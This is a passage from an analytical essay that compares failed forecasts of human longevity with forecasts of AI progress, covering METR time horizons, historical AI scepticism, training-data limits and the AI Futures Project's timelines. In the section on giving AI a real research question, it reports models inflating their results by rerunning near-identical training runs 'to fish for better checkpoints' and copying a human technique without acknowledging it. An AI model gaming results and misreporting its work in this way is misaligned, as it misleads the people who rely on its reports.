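They also ran simulations, in which fitted curves erred in a consistent direction. Before growth reaches its true inflection point, the estimated inflection point tends to fall close to the present, and the estimated limit tends to be about twice the current value. The fit to METR's data had both features. They recommend treating such an estimate of the limit as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth is strongly held back from early on, in which case it is an upper bound.

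Forecasts of oil production and COVID-19 infections show the same pattern. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many others have since predicted an imminent peak, but production was still rising when Sandberg and colleagues wrote. A July 2020 paper forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, and by the following year the count was at least ten times that. Both quantities do have a limit, since oil is finite and an epidemic cannot infect more people than exist, but the forecasts put it far too low.

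Alho's very wide interval for the upper limit of life expectancy reflects the same problem. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) also found an extremely wide range for the upper limit of a logistic curve when its artificial data covered only the early and middle parts of the curve.

### Alexander's 22% and METR's new figures

The writer Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in May 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He agreed that every exponential eventually flattens but objected to assuming that the flattening begins at the time of the analysis. By then METR had measured a newer model, whose horizon did not follow the curve Ge and colleagues had fitted. He compared their fit with the UN's repeated predictions that the decline in birth rates was about to slow, and with official forecasters' repeated predictions that the growth of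 solar power would level off.

Alexander argued that the best forecast comes from understanding what drives a trend, and he recommended Gott's rule for anyone who lacks that understanding. He dated the current era of AI progress to 2019, which made it seven years old. Under the rule, the chance that it would end within two more years was 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

As with life expectancy, the result depends on the starting date, which the rule doesn't specify. Alexander also mentioned 2017, which gives 18%. Ge and colleagues' account suggests starting in September 2024 with the first reasoning model, which gives about 55%.

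Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

| Period | Doubling time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 210 days | METR |
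| 2024 | about 185 days | Greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | Greenblatt |
| November 2026 report | about 110 days | METR |

The middle rows come from Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

A horizon of 27 hours is about six times the limit that the February sigmoid implied. The tasks have changed since then, and the horizons are less certain than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But even 27 hours divided by 2.3 is almost 12 hours, more than twice the implied limit.

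METR's original trend was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon would have produced about 10 hours by November 2026. The trend had changed, as Ge and colleagues said it would, but growth had sped up instead of slowing. Gott's rule gives the chance that a trend will change, not the direction of the change. The trend's survival from May to November also only weakly supports his 22%, because even the version that starts in 2024 gave it a 77% chance of lasting that long.

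*Position*, a version of the sigmoid paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, still puts the inflection point in the past. The two-part model is harder to refute, because it allows for a new breakthrough without defining one. Olshansky's 1990 ceiling has a similar exception for treatments that slow ageing.

### Dreyfus, Lighthill and the wall

Earlier critics based their arguments on what AI programs could not do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in a 1965 paper for RAND and then in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that people rely on practical skill and a sense of context that nobody can write down as rules. He mocked the chess programs of the day, and in 1967 MIT's Mac Hack beat him. Thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Dreyfus was more accurate about language and vision. Programs that followed handwritten rules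 made slow progress there, and the systems that eventually succeeded learned from examples. He had a good argument against handwritten rules, but the title of his book extended it to computers in general.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He argued that methods that worked on toy examples would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities a program must consider grows exponentially with the size of the problem. He called this the combinatorial explosion. British funding for AI fell sharply after his report. The explosion does defeat programs that try every possibility, and Go has more legal positions than there are atoms in the observable universe. But DeepMind's AlphaGo learned which few moves were worth examining, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

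The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022) that making neural networks larger would not fix their factual errors and unreliable reasoning, and that they needed to be combined with systems that manipulate symbols. But progress continued. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and the best public models now reach about 400 times that. Marcus can fairly reply that models still make things up, and that many of them now write and run ordinary programs, which is a form of the combination he wanted.

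*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) collects similar cases from economics. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could specify step by step. After neural networks proved this wrong, economists began to describe AI as a cheap way to make predictions, which fit the systems of the mid-2010s but not those that write essays and software. A 2016 table of what AI could do includes neither programming nor mathematics.

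Whelpton and colleagues made much the same mistake in 1947, when they judged future medicine by the medicine they knew. But Erdil's examples need the same caution as Oeppen and Vaupel's list of ceilings, because he chose them to show that such forecasts fail. Some technological limits do hold. Alexander points out that the airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h for decades. Jet engines of that kind could go little faster, and no government wanted to pay for something better.

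### Limits with a proof

A few limits on computing are certain. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a decider existed, someone could write a second program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The decider would be wrong about this second program, so no such decider can exist.

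No future AI will have a method that works in every case, because this proof rules one out. People have no general method either, but programs can still settle the question for a great many particular cases.

Another proof shows how a real limit can lead to a doubtful one. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the perceptron, a simple neural network. In its most basic form, it adds up weighted inputs and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold θ. No choice of weights makes it output "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both off, the output must be "no", so θ cannot be negative. Each input alone must give "yes", so both weights w₁ and w₂ must exceed θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, and therefore greater than θ, so the perceptron also outputs "yes" when both inputs are on.

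That result still stands, but a network with one more layer can do the task easily. Minsky and Papert suspected, without proof, that extra layers would not help much in general. They turned out to be wrong, and today's leading models are networks with many layers.

There is also a strong argument against a physical limit on abilities that people already have, because a person who can do a task shows that physics allows it, just as one long-lived country was enough to refute a biological ceiling. Erdil puts the brain's computing power at roughly 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^24 operations over the first 30 years of life, which is about a billion seconds. The largest AI training runs passed that total around 2023. His estimate for the brain could be wrong by a large factor, and knowing that a method exists does not tell anyone how to find it.

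### Running out of text

Some of the clearest numbers in current claims about AI's constraints concern training data. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of usable human-written text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. (A token is a word or part of a word.) That was about 20 times the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta had used to train its Llama 3 models. If training sets kept growing at their recent pace, developers would use all of the text between 2026 and 2032.

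This estimate puts a limit on the supply of text, not on what models can do. The finite supply is a real constraint, but nobody has proved that models will always need more text. A person learns to read and reason from a tiny fraction of the available text. Developers also train models on text written by other models and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Alexander notes that researchers keep finding ways around such limits and that nobody knows how long they will succeed.

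The argument has also led to one wrong forecast already. In 2022 the same researchers expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They have since moved the forecast to a later window, which has now opened and runs until 2032. METR's measurements show no slowdown so far. The new estimate could still prove right, but the measurements suggest that running short of human text would raise costs before it stopped progress.

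Some economists expect computing power to be the bottleneck, because researchers need it to test ideas no matter how many AI supplies. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that AI has already about doubled the speed of research without hitting this bottleneck. He thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the argument, but he still finds it plausible that a bottleneck will appear later.

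### Where the comparison with longevity breaks down

Life expectancy is measured in years, which were the same length in 1840 as in 2025, but AI has no comparable unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. He says nobody can establish that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" without a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements.

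Time horizons come closest to a fixed unit because they are measured in human working hours, but equal ratios of hours are not equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and early 2025 was easier than it looked, but this cannot explain the fast doubling since then, because leading models had already passed 30 minutes.

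Measures of AI progress also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so a plot of scores will flatten into a sigmoid because of the test's maximum, even if the models keep improving. Time horizons have no such maximum, but measuring them requires tasks long enough that the best models fail. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Demographers can extend their series by a year simply by counting deaths, but extending time horizons requires longer tasks, which are expensive because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

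The AI record is also much shorter, at seven years compared with more than 160, and the progress in it depends on spending that cannot keep growing at the same rate. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion would cost more than $6 trillion ten years later, about a fifth of the present American economy. Progress could continue after spending growth slows, but more of it would have to come from cheaper chips and better methods.

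These differences weaken the case for applying any number from the longevity record to AI, including the 75% to 80% chance that a ceiling slightly above the current record will fail. An AI limit that close to today's value is even more likely to fail, because AI would reach it within months at the current growth rate. The chance that a distant limit will fail depends on the constraint behind it, and the longevity record offers little evidence about chips, data or money.

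### Wrong about the limit, right about the pace

The United Nations dropped the maximum life expectancy from its projections after countries kept passing it, but continued to assume that gains would slow. Gains in the longest-lived countries have slowed since about 2000. AI sceptics could likewise be right that progress will slow, even if they are wrong about a limit, and their strongest current arguments are about pace.

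Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error. These gains may run out, as the gains in life expectancy from saving infants did. Life expectancy kept rising after that only because death rates among the old began to fall. The equivalent for AI would be progress on work that requires judgement.

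*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. But death rates at age 85 looked just as hard to reduce in 1950, so weak results today are little evidence of whether a limit exists.

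In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from inside AI companies to question the pace of AI progress. Forecasts that extend METR's chart implied that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam derives a figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work and about 9 minutes for Google, so the forecast is 133 times the first figure and 177 times the second. By his account, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Part of the gap comes from the forecasts rather than METR's measurements, because METR's own figure of 27 hours is for success half the time, and the length at 80% must be shorter. But even a much smaller gap would matter to anyone who expects benchmark results to carry over directly to ordinary work.

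Sceptics who expect a slowdown could make a checkable prediction, such as that the best public models will have horizons of less than 100 hours in November 2027. Horizons will reach about 270 hours by then if they keep doubling every 3.6 months, and about 90 hours if the doubling time returns to seven months. The prediction specifies a quantity, a population and a deadline. To make it possible to score, sceptics would need to add a probability, and METR would need tasks long enough to tell the two outcomes apart.

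## What the record says about claims that an AI breakthrough is imminent

Like sceptics, people who expect an AI breakthrough soon can make checkable predictions. The failed promises of radical life extension suggest what to look for in those predictions.

A date is useful only with a measure of what should have happened by then, and AI forecasts often leave that measure vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates six events that people may mean when they say how little time remains. These events could be years apart, and they include AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and human extinction.

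A forecast that depends on a condition, such as the research funding de Grey assumed, also needs a probability that the condition will be met. Suppose a forecaster gives a breakthrough a 60% chance by a certain date if governments don't intervene, and a 75% chance that they won't. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%, so quoting the 60% without its condition is misleading.

The evidence should also come from whatever the claim is about. Promises of longer human lives relied on results in worms and mice. In AI, the usual substitute is a task whose answer a computer can check, but the promised breakthrough often concerns work in which nobody knows the answer in advance.

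Earlier versions of a forecast also help in judging it. Kurzweil postponed his date for escape velocity by about six years as the original date approached. Forecasters can reasonably change their dates, but the direction of the next change should be hard to guess, because someone who expects to postpone a date next year already has a reason to postpone it now. Repeated postponement is therefore a bad sign, while changes in both directions suggest that the forecaster is responding to evidence.

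### Four steps at 80% each

Many promises depend on several things all going right. For escape velocity to happen, a treatment that slows ageing in mice must work in people, the effect must be large, trials must confirm it quickly, and better treatments must arrive before the first users grow old. If each step has an 80% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴ = 41%, so the forecast will probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed.

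Steps are seldom independent, so the general rule uses conditional probabilities:

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A, B) · P(D | A, B, C)

Here P(B | A) is the chance of B given that A has happened. Suppose that ageing is equally likely to be easy or hard to change, and that each step has a 95% chance of success if it is easy and a 65% chance if it is hard. Before anyone knows which is true, each step has an 80% chance of success. But success at the first step is evidence that ageing is easy to change, which raises the chance of success at the second to 83%.

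| Step | Chance of this step, independent | Chance of getting this far | Chance of this step, correlated | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 83% | 66% |
| 3 | 80% | 51% | 85% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 88% | 50% |

The chance that all four steps succeed would be 80% if they always succeeded or failed together, but it could be as low as 20% if no two ever failed together.

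Ignoring the correlation between successive stages can make a forecaster far too sceptical. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination could fail, considered a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at about a 2% chance of success. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first few stages is probably a strong one, so the odds at the later stages should have been better than even.

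*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) splits the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research and so speed up progress; this will quickly produce systems far better than people at almost every mental task; and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Davidson splits the first claim into two parts: that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. He thinks recent evidence strongly supports the first part and moderately supports the second, which makes them correlated.

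Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes how far the correlation extends. Many people with later forecasts think AI could master AI research and still lack the data to match experts in other fields. Evidence about AI research is irrelevant to whether AI can match those experts, so it should not change their minds about that.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

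Most of this argument concerns one forecast, from a small group called the AI Futures Project. The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. On 10 November 2026, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That is the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

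Their most important evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

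Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. One way to get that figure is to attribute 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8 = 1.74. But the doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. By the same arithmetic, an acceleration of 1.4 would put AI's contribution at only 1.3. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

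The result surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%. Either the model or the measurement was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues looked mainly for errors in the model.

An example with invented numbers shows why they should also doubt the measurement. Suppose that a study like METR's would report a speed-up of 1.7 or more 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Starting from 4%, the chance that it is real becomes

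0.04 × 0.6 / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

The true figure should be higher than 4%, since the forecasters had reasons to distrust their own estimate. But a surprising result from an imprecise study should move a forecast only part of the way toward that result.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival date in several ways. "Research taste" in the table means skill at choosing promising experiments.

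| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in general ability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone | During 2027 |
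| Full model, using only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 now | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. Several use METR's study, and others use data from Anthropic or reports by people who work with the models. An error shared by these sources would shift several rows at once, just as one long rise in life expectancy broke all the ceilings.

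In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had published a simpler calculation for the full automation of programming, a less demanding milestone. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If u − 1 keeps doubling every D months, the time until u reaches a target is

D · log₂((target − 1) / (u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put the present speed-up at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the target at 20. That gives 5 × log₂ 19 = 21 months, or May 2028. A METR study found a present speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 would bring it forward to about September 2027, but a doubling time of 10 months would delay it to early 2030. The forecast therefore depends more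 on how fast the speed-up grows than on its present value, much as the forecast of a life expectancy of 100 depended on the slope of the record line.

### How often the dates have moved

The group has published its past forecasts, so it is easy to check whether the predicted date keeps moving later. The table gives the year by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland each saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they now define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

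| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The forecast dates for an AI breakthrough moved much earlier until 2024, later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, whereas Kurzweil's date kept moving later. The forecasters gave reasons for most of the changes. In April 2026, for example, they cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the sudden usefulness of programming agents.

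But the changes are large compared with the time remaining. Kokotajlo's median moved back by about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026. Lifland's August forecast for automated programming had a median of January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. Three months later, he thought a harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027. Another year of evidence could easily move the dates by a year or two in either direction.

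The original AI 2027 scenario has done fairly well so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. None of the longevity promises that have come due was nearly as close. Kokotajlo and colleagues had called 2027 the most likely single year and put their medians somewhat later, though some newspapers treated 2027 as a confident prediction. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecaster allows for long delays.

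The November forecast has a deadline and a definition, but it is still hard to score because the definition depends on what a company would prefer in a hypothetical choice. Testing that preference would mean firing all the company's researchers, which no company is likely to do. The word "likely" could also mean 55% or 90%. Lifland and colleagues gave no probability for a deliberate slowdown, although they recommend an industry-wide pause. Mowshowitz, who agrees with much of their argument, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%.

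### Giving AI a real research question

Two studies tested more directly whether AI can do the work required of a superhuman researcher. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of improving a trained language model. They compared the results with a technique from a paper recently published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

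On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal running time it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs and taking advantage of random variation. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A human would have to check such work closely, which reduces the time it saves.

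Newer models did better, but the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partially copying the human technique, without acknowledging that it had done so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several poor results. Neither matched the human result despite having the idea, so models still have difficulty implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

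*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using questions from two unpublished papers by human researchers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

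The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented computers that kept crashing, but their judgement was poor. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

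Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve co-authors for predictions beforehand. Their median estimate of the chance that the agents would produce a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but this did not happen. Even specialists found it hard to predict which parts of the work AI could do.

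Two papers and one training technique are a small sample. The graders had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers, though a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Companies have since released stronger models, and progress on real work can be quick. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65% for the best two models on Epoch AI's own tasks, after an earlier, smaller attempt in which AI failed every task.

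These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. AI that runs experiments and repairs code can speed up a research team considerably even if people still choose the direction. Some research may need little more than that. Kirgis and colleagues cite runs by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat a human baseline for training a small language model quickly. In autonomous runs without internet access, Prime Intellect found that no agent produced a fundamentally new method and that the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. Nobody knows how much of AI progress comes from such small improvements. If most of it does, a company could replace its researchers before AI can do what the two studies tested.

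### Forecasts that came too early and too late

Early AI researchers were badly wrong about dates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. (Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, but in 1967 he had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation.) By 1985 no machine had come close to fulfilling either forecast.

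Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. In 2025 American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, according to the magazine Works in Progress. AI was by then good at detecting many specific abnormalities, but radiologists also examine unusual cases, consult with other doctors and take responsibility for the result. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

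For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. The predicted date therefore tended to recede as time passed, though across many forecasters rather than through one forecaster's revisions. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts, but Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and they accepted the correction.

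Since about 2020, forecasts of AI progress have more often been too late than too early. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing AI would need by comparing it with the human brain and with evolution. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces this approach back to Hans Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg. Cotra's median date for AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

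Nobody can check Cotra's date yet, but one of her assumptions already looks too cautious. She assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, for language models, it had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computing needed 16-fold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 33,000-fold.

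Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on particular tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting world events) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. That month, the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI had built from research-level problems to keep the test hard for AI. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

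Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a company leader predicted something within six months, six to eighteen months would have been a good estimate. Epoch AI found that some forecasts for 2025 also predicted too much progress.

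### Why the longevity failure rate does not carry over

Three failures in three cases gave the next dated promise of radical life extension an 80% chance of failing under Laplace's rule. It would be a mistake to use that figure for AI, because no treatment has yet slowed human ageing, while AI has had several successes, including the defeat of the best Go players, gold-medal results in mathematics and programs that write most ordinary software. Some of the early promises about AI also came true, though late. In 1957 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and a computer beat the champion forty years later.

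AI researchers can also learn from their mistakes sooner than researchers on ageing, because a company can test an idea about AI in days or weeks, while a trial of a treatment for ageing takes years. A forecaster who is wrong about AI in 2027 will see most of the evidence that year, and can find out why much sooner than someone who promised longer lives by 2050.

AI has progressed faster than recent forecasts mainly on tests with clear answers. That gives less support to forecasts about whole jobs, where Simon's and Hinton's predictions were too early. A superhuman AI researcher would have to do a whole job, including the part that AI still did badly in the studies by Owen and Bye and by Kirgis and colleagues. However, AI is already speeding up AI research, which was not true of radiology in 2016 or of AI in 1965. A chance somewhat below one half for 2027, close to Mowshowitz's estimate,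 seems easier to defend than "likely", and the chance of such a researcher actually arriving is lower still if a deliberate slowdown is a real possibility.
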